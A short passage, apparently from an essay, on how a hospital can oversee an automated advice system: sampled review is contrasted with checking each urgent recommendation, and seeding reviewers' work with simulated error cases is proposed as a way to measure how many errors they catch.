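Reviewing a sample takes the least work and can show how often a system errs, but it protects only the patients whose cases a reviewer reaches in time. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be useless for the man with chest pain, who could die before anyone opened his record. For decisions like his, a clinician has to check the advice before acting on it, and the hospital needs to know how often that check catches errors. It could find out by adding simulated cases with known errors to the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.
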